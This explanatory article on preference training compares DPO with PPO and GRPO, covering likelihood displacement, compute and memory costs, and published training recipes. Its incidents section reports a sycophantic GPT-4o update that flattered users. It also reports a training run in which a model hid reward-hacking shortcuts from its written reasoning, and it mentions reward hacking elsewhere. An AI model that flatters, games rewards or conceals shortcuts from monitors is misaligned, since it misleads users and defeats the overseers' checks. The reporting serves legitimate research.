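A small example shows how this can happen. A language model chooses its next token by comparing an internal vector, which represents the text so far, with a vector for each possible token. Suppose there are three tokens, "No" with the vector (1, 0), "Never" with (1.5, 1) and "Yes" with (−1, 0), and a developer trains the model to prefer "No" to "Never". The DPO step widens the gap between them by moving the internal vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (−0.5, −1).

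A full step in this direction lowers the score of "Never" by 1.75, but it also lowers "No" by 0.5 and raises "Yes" by 0.5. "No" and "Never" are both negative answers, and subtracting one from the other leaves a direction that points slightly away from negative answers. The table shows the resulting probabilities, with β set to 1.

| Steps | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | DPO loss |
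|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.003 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.0004 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

By the third step, the model usually gives the opposite of the preferred answer, but the failure can't be detected from the loss, which is close to zero.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) observed the same effect in real models. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of preferred responses. In their simplest experiment, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. Each answer was one token long. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

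A drop in the preferred answer's probability was sometimes harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that replaced it included "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space in front, so the meaning did not change.

The effect was more serious when the researchers used DPO to train models to refuse dangerous requests. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench test set and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model classified the responses as refusals or non-refusals, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal. If both responses were the same kind, a general reward model chose the winner.

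After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Google's smaller Gemma-2B-IT. Both models showed similar drops on held-out test prompts. The training was meant only to increase refusals, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

This is partly because the models already refused most of these requests, so both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. For most of its training, DPO therefore lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, much as it did with "No" and "Never".

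Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's internal vectors to find the pairs that most reduce the probability of preferred responses during training. They add up the vectors for each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the probability of preferred responses fell more for groups with higher scores. A simpler measure of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict these falls.

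Filtering the training data to the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented it, but filtering increased refusals more. Both remedies keep DPO simple, but a developer first has to discover the problem, and a falling training loss does not reveal it.

This finding points to a drawback of collecting comparisons between a model's own responses. Such pairs reduce the mismatch between the data and the policy, but the two responses are often very alike. In the same study, DPO on more varied responses, written by several models and labelled by people, did not lower the probability of preferred responses. A developer collecting pairs from one model may therefore need to select those in which the responses differ in the quality being trained.

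Rafailov and colleagues give another reason why a fall in the probability of preferred responses need not be a failure. Developers often train the reference model to imitate the preferred responses before they start DPO. Those responses are then roughly a sample from the reference model, and the average log ratio of their probabilities under the policy and the reference model is approximately

−KL(π_ref ‖ π).

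This quantity is zero at the start and can only fall as the policy moves away, whatever the policy learns. In their experiments, the win rate improved as the quantity began to fall, then declined as it fell further. Some decrease was therefore normal during improvement, and only a large one was a bad sign. Razin and colleagues agree that displacement is probably often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO has worked well.

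The experiments did not include reinforcement learning. A reward model that scored new responses might have detected the shift towards harmful answers, but if it had been trained mostly on pairs of refusals, it might not have learned that such answers were bad.

### A broken output format

One of the few experiments that ran both methods and recorded a specific failure involved audio equipment. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. The model has to answer with two numbers between −6 and 6 in square brackets, and the loudspeaker can't use any other format.

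The researchers built the reward from about 90,000 records of listeners accepting or rejecting particular settings. They divided the density of accepted settings by the density of all settings offered to map how likely listeners were to accept each setting. GRPO used this map as its reward, and badly formatted answers received the lowest possible score, −1. DPO learned from pairs of answers that the researchers ranked with the same map.

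The table shows the share of answers in the correct format for requests about the clarity of voices, a subject missing from the training data.

| β | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

GRPO kept the format even when β was zero, so nothing held the policy near the reference model. A malformed answer scored −1, which made the policy less likely to repeat it. Stylianou and colleagues argue that DPO lacks this correction because its fixed pairs can't include new kinds of error that appear during training.

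The explanation is plausible, but the results only partly fit it. Raising β steadily improved the smaller DPO model's formatting, but the larger model's score fell from 69% to 10% when β rose from 0.5 to 1.0. The 0% in the first row, where β = 0, may describe untrained models working from a short prompt. Both implicit rewards are zero at that setting, so the standard DPO loss stays at 0.69 and the policy learns nothing.

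DPO also had problems besides formatting. At β = 1.0, the smaller DPO model used the correct format almost every time, but its settings scored 0.30 on a scale where the point on the map that listeners liked best scores 1. The GRPO model scored 0.50.

The experiment supports checking new responses during training, which online DPO could also do. It is not evidence for a learned reward model, because GRPO's reward came from a map of listeners' choices and a format check. The researchers did not use simpler safeguards, such as restricting the model to valid tokens when it writes an answer.

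DPO kept the format intact when it started from a better policy. Stylianou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO first, then with DPO on pairs generated by the new policy, with the best settings from the map added. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.60, and its format was correct every time. This was the best of five versions that differed in how many responses GRPO sampled for each prompt. In three of the others, adding DPO lowered the score, once to 0.27. The best version averaged 0.58 when repeated with four random seeds, so its improvement was not just luck.

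### Two incidents at AI companies

Companies sometimes publish accounts of training that went wrong. These accounts can establish that a failure happens outside controlled experiments and show how developers traced the cause. They can't show how often the failure happens, because companies choose which training runs and problems to report. They also can't show whether another method would have done better, unless the company trained a second model to find out.

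On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It began to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

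The incident illustrates a risk of combining rewards. Developers can weaken the effect of a good signal, without changing the signal itself, by adding another that rewards different behavior. The new signal can pass its own tests and still change the balance between the others.

Having separate signals did not help OpenAI notice the problem before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release evaluations measured sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive results and released the model.

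The separate signals were more useful afterwards, because they helped OpenAI identify the user ratings as a likely contributor. OpenAI had made several changes at once, however, and did not reach this judgement by removing them one at a time. For the immediate repair, OpenAI first changed the instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, then restored an earlier version of the model. A company using DPO could have done the same.

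DPO might well have produced the same fault, because a developer could turn the ratings into comparisons, and if people tend to reward agreement, DPO would teach the policy to agree. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, training on volunteers' votes made the model less safe with both DPO and PPO, but more so with DPO.

The second incident concerns the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers read this reasoning to check for reward hacking, where a model earns the reward through a shortcut without doing the task properly. If training also acts on the reasoning, the model may learn to hide its shortcuts instead of giving them up.

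Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, analyzes a small training run that put this kind of pressure on the reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to hacking, a measure of how openly the model discussed shortcuts, appeared 61% less often in its reasoning. But features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

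A rough calculation shows how misleading the written reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start and left 11 of them out of its reasoning. If the total grew by 26%, it would take 126 at the end and leave out about 46. The number of hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but a developer who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen an improvement.

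Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward process no longer had access to the reasoning, and discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the fall in the other run, though a single pair of small runs can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

DPO can have the same problem. If judges can see the reasoning and mark down responses that admit to a shortcut, the policy can learn to leave out the admission. Under either method, the obvious precaution is to hide the reasoning from the person or model judging the response. Developers with a separate scorer can test that precaution by changing what the scorer sees and training again, but with offline DPO they would also need judges who had not seen the reasoning to relabel the stored pairs.

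## What developers have chosen and what it costs

DPO takes less computation than PPO, and Meta and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) both cited this when they explained their training recipes in 2024. Reinforcement learning has since grown, and for some models it now uses more GPU time than pretraining. Much of this growth involves rewards from tests or AI graders, so it is weak evidence about whether to use DPO or a reward model fitted to comparisons.

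### Memory

Training a parameter takes much more memory than storing it. In a common setup, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for two running averages used by Adam, the usual optimization algorithm. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 128 GB during training and 16 GB when frozen.

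PPO trains the policy and value network and keeps the reward and reference models frozen. If each of the four has 8 billion parameters, they take 288 GB of memory. DPO trains one model and keeps another frozen, which takes 144 GB at the same model size. On GPUs with 80 GB of memory, PPO therefore needs at least four and DPO at least two. Neither total includes the memory for generating text or for activations, the intermediate results that training stores for each token. *WeChat-YATT* (2025), which describes a training library, notes that coordinating several models in RLHF greatly increases both the activations and the number of parameters.

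The table applies the same accounting to cheaper versions of both methods.

| Method, with an 8-billion-parameter policy | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, all models the same size | Policy, value network | Reward model, reference model | 288 GB |
| PPO, with a value network and reward model of 1 billion parameters each | Policy, value network | Reward model, reference model | 162 GB |
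| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 160 GB |
| GRPO with a program as the reward | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 128 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model, training an adapter | Adapter | Starting model, reward model | 33 GB |
| DPO, training an adapter | Adapter | Starting model | 17 GB |

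PPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO when all the models are the same size. For InstructGPT, which had a 175-billion-parameter policy but a 6-billion-parameter reward model and value network, PPO would have needed about 3,260 GB and DPO about 3,150 GB, a difference of 3%.

GRPO saves the most memory by dropping the value network. If a program also replaces the reward model in scoring responses, GRPO needs no more memory for its models than DPO does. Some developers remove the KL penalty too, which makes the reference model unnecessary and brings the total down to 128 GB.

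An adapter is a small set of trainable parameters that developers add to a frozen model. One with 40 million parameters needs only 0.64 GB. Switching it off restores the starting model, so training doesn't need a second copy as the reference. However, an adapter narrows the range of policies that training can reach, and in theory DPO can fall short of RLHF when that range is restricted.

### Time spent generating responses

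Offline DPO trains on existing responses, whose tokens a GPU can process all at once, while a model writing a new response has to produce its tokens one after another. The research firm SemiAnalysis says GRPO requires an especially large amount of generation because the model attempts each question several times.

Generation also uses memory not included in the table. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache. For Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 131 KB per token. If GRPO generates 64 responses of 8,000 tokens at the same time, the cache takes 67 GB, about half the memory needed to train the policy.

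The cost rises quickly for agents, which take many turns and wait for tools to respond. In a November lecture, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) showed figures from Microsoft AI covering a million attempts from one day of a production training run.

| Task | Median time per attempt | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
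| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

If a developer waits for every response in a batch to finish before updating the policy, the GPUs that finish early sit idle. Large training systems therefore work asynchronously, updating the policy while some responses are still being generated. Parts of a long response may then come from an older version of the policy, so training is no longer fully online. Lanchantin and colleagues' results suggest that a short delay does little harm, at least on mathematics problems.

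Asynchronous training creates another engineering problem, which Lambert (2026) discusses in a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*. Developers normally generate text with one program and train with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. An exact correction multiplies the ratios of these probabilities for all the tokens in a response. If each ratio were off by 0.1% in the same direction, the product over 10,000 tokens would be off by a factor of about 22,000. DPO doesn't need this correction, because its loss doesn't use the probability that the generating program gave a response.

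PPO took about three times as many GPU hours as DPO in He and colleagues' experiments. When Ai2's researchers compared the methods for Tulu 3, PPO used about 14 times as much machine time as DPO. A PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about four hours on one. PPO scored slightly lower, though the researchers had not tuned it carefully.

Online DPO loses part of this advantage because it also has to generate and judge responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai's iterative DPO took 2.9 times as long as their offline version. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to choose online DPO over GRPO.

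### Labels and tuning

Offline DPO and a reward model can learn from the same comparisons, so the first batch of labels costs the same under either method. According to Lambert's textbook, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgement from a language model costs less than a cent. At those prices, a dataset the size of the one Stiennon and colleagues released would cost at least $65,000 to label with human judges and less than $650 with a model.

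When a developer wants to train on new responses, a reward model can score them for only the cost of running it. Without one, the developer has to pay people for more judgements or use a language model as the judge. Online DPO can use either a reward model or a language model to judge responses, so developers can save money by automating the judgements under both methods.

Tuning can take more GPU time than the final training run. Trying each combination of settings that He and colleagues list just once would take about 450 GPU hours for DPO and 870 for PPO. The PPO figure is somewhat too high because the researchers could reuse the reward model, but both figures are many times the GPU hours needed for a single run. PPO also has more settings to get wrong, as Xu and colleagues found when their basic version made a code model worse.

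Reinforcement learning for agents requires engineering work that offline DPO does not. Each attempt at a coding task needs a sandbox, an isolated computer where the model can run programs safely. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection AI, which released the open model Beam in October 2026, ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for experiments and evaluations. At its peak, the company used 883,006 virtual processors in 23 clusters.

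Developers may also pay to supervise training. Lambert cites OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its models' reasoning adds about 20% to the cost of the generation being monitored.

### Choosing prompts before generating responses

A developer can cut the cost of online training by using fewer prompts, if those prompts are informative. *Less is More* (2025) applied this idea to iterative DPO. Using only 25% of the newly generated data, its model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 55.0% on AlpacaEval 2. But this kind of selection ranks pairs by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, so the developer has to generate and score all the responses first.

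If generating and scoring responses takes 70% of the computation and training on them takes 30%, training on only a quarter of the pairs saves about 23% of the total. Selecting a quarter of the prompts before generating anything would save 75%, minus the computation used to select them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, developed DOTA, a method that works in rounds, selecting a small subset of prompts each time and generating responses only for those. It rates each pair of responses by its estimated gradient size, or how strongly the pair would change the current policy. Pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin get a low rating, even if the reward model gives the two responses very different scores.

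Computing that gradient exactly would require running both the policy and the reference model. The researchers show that the reference model's contribution is negligible when the two models stay close, which can happen in online training. DOTA can therefore estimate the gradient's size using only the probabilities the policy gives the two responses.

In tests with Llama 3 8B and two smaller Qwen 3 models, DOTA reduced computation by a factor of three without lowering performance across 13 tasks. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. This reduction applies to online direct methods, and the researchers did not set out to compare them with PPO or GRPO.

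Choosing prompts at random might achieve the same result. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random selection in online DPO and concludes that random selection is hard to beat. If a random third of the prompts worked as well as DOTA's selection, the saving would come from having started with too many prompts.

Choosing prompts matters in reinforcement learning too. With GRPO, prompts that are always too easy or too hard waste all the compute used to generate responses, because every response to a given prompt receives the same reward.

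### The recipes of 2024

Developers' published recipes show which of these drawbacks they accepted. Most recipes combine several stages, and the order of these stages has changed over time.

| Model | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Supervised training, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Six rounds of supervised training and DPO |
| Qwen2, 2024 | Supervised training, offline DPO, online DPO |
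| Tulu 3, 2024 | Supervised training, DPO, PPO with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Supervised training, GRPO, supervised training, GRPO |
| Llama 4, 2025 | Supervised training, online reinforcement learning, DPO |
| Olmo 3, 2025 | Supervised training, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta chose DPO because it wanted a simple procedure and considered reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation on large models and performed better, particularly at following instructions. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters. If every model in PPO had been that size, PPO would have needed about 14,600 GB of memory, not counting activations and generation, compared with 7,300 GB for DPO.

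Meta still used a reward model for Llama 3, but only to choose examples for supervised training. For each prompt, the language model typically generated 10 to 30 responses, and Meta kept the one the reward model scored highest. Meta then trained the model with DPO, mainly on the latest human comparisons of responses from the best models of earlier rounds. Repeating this process kept the compared responses fairly close to what the current policy would write, without generating text during DPO.

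DPO was simpler than PPO for Meta, but Meta also had to change the DPO loss to make it work reliably. Its researchers left out formatting tokens, which appear in both responses, because including them sometimes made the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. They added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response, one of the remedies that Razin and colleagues tested against likelihood displacement.

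Alibaba trained Qwen2 with DPO in two stages, according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The policy first learned from a fixed set of preference pairs. In the second stage, online DPO, a reward model chose the pairs. The report calls both stages reinforcement learning from human feedback, although neither used PPO or another policy-gradient method.

Yang and colleagues explain how they reduced the need for human labels when training Qwen2. People ranked some of the responses, but programs and language models produced many of the other preference pairs. For mathematics, a pair could be a correct and an incorrect solution. For code, the researchers ran each program against tests, and for instructions with limits such as a maximum length, they had a model write a Python function to check the response. They trained Qwen2 with DPO, using both these verifiable checks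 and a learned reward model. They do not explain in the report why they preferred DPO to PPO.

Ai2 used DPO and reinforcement learning for different purposes in training Tulu 3. It first used DPO to train the model on general preferences, with GPT-4o judging responses from Tulu's own supervised model and from other models. It then used PPO to train the model on mathematics problems and precise instructions, where a program could check the answer. Ai2 did not use PPO for the preference stage as well because, in its comparison, PPO took much longer to train than DPO and did not score higher.

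### Recipes as evidence

A recipe shows that a method worked well enough to release a model, but rarely whether another method would have worked better. For example, Qwen2's 72-billion-parameter chat model scored 69.0 on MATH, compared with 42.5 for its predecessor, but the newer model was already ahead by 17.0 points (51.1 to 34.1) before post-training. Yang and colleagues attribute the chat model's performance to both the better pretrained model and improved post-training data and techniques. Outsiders can't tell how much of the remaining gain came from DPO.

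Meta's statement about PPO is stronger evidence because its researchers tried both methods. But they published no side-by-side scores, so a reader can't judge how well they tuned PPO. Ai2 did publish a comparison, but described its PPO runs as untuned.

Developers also reuse methods for which they already have software and experienced staff. A company with a working DPO or PPO pipeline may keep it even if the other method would produce a slightly better model.

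### DPO before and after reinforcement learning

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it trained without DPO. Lambert describes the release as the start of an era in which large-scale reinforcement learning became central to post-training. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with GRPO alone, without supervised examples, and used it to help produce reasoning examples for R1. R1 went through supervised training, reinforcement learning on reasoning, a second round of supervised training on selected responses, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

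The two rounds of reinforcement learning used different rewards. For reasoning, DeepSeek checked answers with rules instead of learned reward models, because its researchers had found that policies exploited learned rewards in long training runs. In the final round, reward models judged helpfulness and harmlessness on general requests. Although R1 is often cited as an example of what reinforcement learning can do, its developers limited the part that most resembled classic RLHF. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking.

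Meta changed its approach for Llama 4 in April 2025. Its announcement describes light supervised training, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage. Meta had found that too much supervised training and DPO early could restrict the model's exploration during reinforcement learning and lower its accuracy in reasoning, code and mathematics. It removed more than half of the supervised examples, which a Llama model had marked as easy, and kept only prompts of medium or high difficulty for reinforcement learning. The final DPO stage dealt with remaining problems in response quality.

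The restriction Meta describes is plausible because, if DPO makes a policy's responses less varied, GRPO is more likely to sample a group of attempts that all fail in the same way, which gives it nothing to learn from. However, Meta changed the model's architecture, data and prompts at the same time as the order of training, so Llama 4's results are not enough to establish that DPO works better as the last step.

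Ai2 kept DPO before reinforcement learning in Olmo 3, released in November 2025, because its researchers had found that DPO could still improve the model when further supervised training on a stronger model's answers no longer helped. DPO did this by contrasting those answers with much worse ones. For the reasoning version, a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred responses and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. The researchers treated the larger model's response as the better one, so nobody had to judge individual pairs. They also found that reinforcement learning produced better results when it started from the DPO model rather than the supervised one.

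Meta's and Ai2's findings can both be true. Olmo 3's preference pairs contrasted good reasoning with much worse reasoning, which could have made correct solutions more common in the samples that reinforcement learning later used. Pairs that mainly teach a style of conversation might narrow the model's range of responses without making it better at solving problems. No published experiment has applied both kinds of pairs before and after the same reinforcement learning run.

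### Specialists combined into one model

By 2026, some developers had stopped putting one model through every stage. Instead, they make several copies of a shared supervised model and turn each into a specialist in one area through its own supervised training and reinforcement learning. A final model then learns from all the specialists by multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Lambert traces this approach to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and recent GPT models among the models trained this way.

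In this last stage, the final model, called the student, writes a response, and the specialist for that subject acts as its teacher. The teacher does not write an answer of its own. It calculates how probable it would have been to write each of the student's tokens, and the student learns from

log(teacher's probability / student's probability).

Suppose the student writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5, while its teacher, the coding specialist, gives it 0.1. The natural log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is −1.6, so training makes the token less probable. If the student gave a token 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the log ratio is 1.1 and training makes the token more probable. Averaged over the student's own responses, the log ratio is the negative KL divergence from the teacher, so it is highest when the student matches the teacher exactly.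 It works like the KL penalty in RLHF, with the teacher in place of the reference model.

Distillation keeps the benefit of training on the policy's own responses and provides a signal at every token instead of one reward at the end. This stage needs no comparisons or reward model because the specialist models have already learned from the rewards or preferences their developers chose.

Training specialists also lets developers choose between DPO and reinforcement learning for each one. A coding specialist could learn from unit tests and a conversational specialist from comparisons, without the two kinds of training interfering with each other until the end. According to Lambert, developers train the specialists with older post-training recipes, which leaves room for DPO.

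### How much computation reinforcement learning now uses

In the December lecture, Lambert compares the GPU hours that three models spent on pretraining and on reinforcement learning.

| Model | Pretraining, GPU hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | About 5% |
| Beam, October 2026 | Under 4.1 million | About 7.1 million | Over 170% |
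| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | About 0.11 million | About 0.44 million | About 400% |

The last ratio is partly an estimate, because Thinking Machines Lab, which developed Inkling 2 Small, reported how long pretraining took but not how many GPUs it used. Lambert also points out that GPU hours do not measure how fully the GPUs were used. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses GPUs less fully, so its share of the calculations is smaller than its share of the hours.

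The ratios can also mislead because less pretraining raises them. Inkling 2 Small has the highest ratio of the three, but its reinforcement learning took only about three times as many GPU hours as R1's. Beam's took about 50 times as many as R1's, on newer and faster GPUs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the model's improvement to both more efficient pretraining and a large reinforcement learning run.

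The available figures for closed laboratories come from outsiders. Lambert reproduces an estimate by SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computation in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%. The figures for the most recent quarters are projections, and even accurate figures would not show which rewards the companies use or whether they also use DPO.

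Where developers do describe their rewards, few of the details concern human comparisons. Beam learned by attempting tasks, with rewards for the results and a penalty for unnecessary tokens. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, told Marshall that a model trained with a naive penalty "will just learn to not solve the task", because writing less is easier than solving it. Liu, Dong and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with their length reward. Reflection responded by training for much longer, and over four weeks the model made more than 100 million attempts, using no more than about four GPU minutes per attempt.

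During training, Inkling 2 Small attempted hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. Unit tests checked whether its code worked, and for many tasks an AI grader also examined the model's approach. Lambert reports that training now relies heavily on AI graders wherever a program cannot check the answer.

Developers give an AI grader written instructions instead of fitting it to a set of comparisons, so it is not a reward model in the classic sense. The distinction is blurry, though, because the grader is a language model that probably learned from human preferences at some stage. Graders are useful for judging an agent's work over hundreds of turns, which would take a person a long time. *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant way to improve models after pretraining.

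Some recent training recipes have no separate DPO stage. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes only two phases for Cursor's coding model, continued pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) likewise presents reinforcement learning as the stage in which its model MAI-Thinking-1 learns to reason and respond. Both models are aimed mainly at work where tests and known answers are plentiful.

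Developers still use DPO, though often for a smaller part of post-training than in 2024. Lambert's November overview of modern post-training describes repeated rounds of training. In each round, a reward model or language-model judge scores new responses, and then DPO, PPO or further supervised training on the best responses updates the policy. Developers can choose a different method for each round or each specialist model, and closed laboratories seldom publish their choices.
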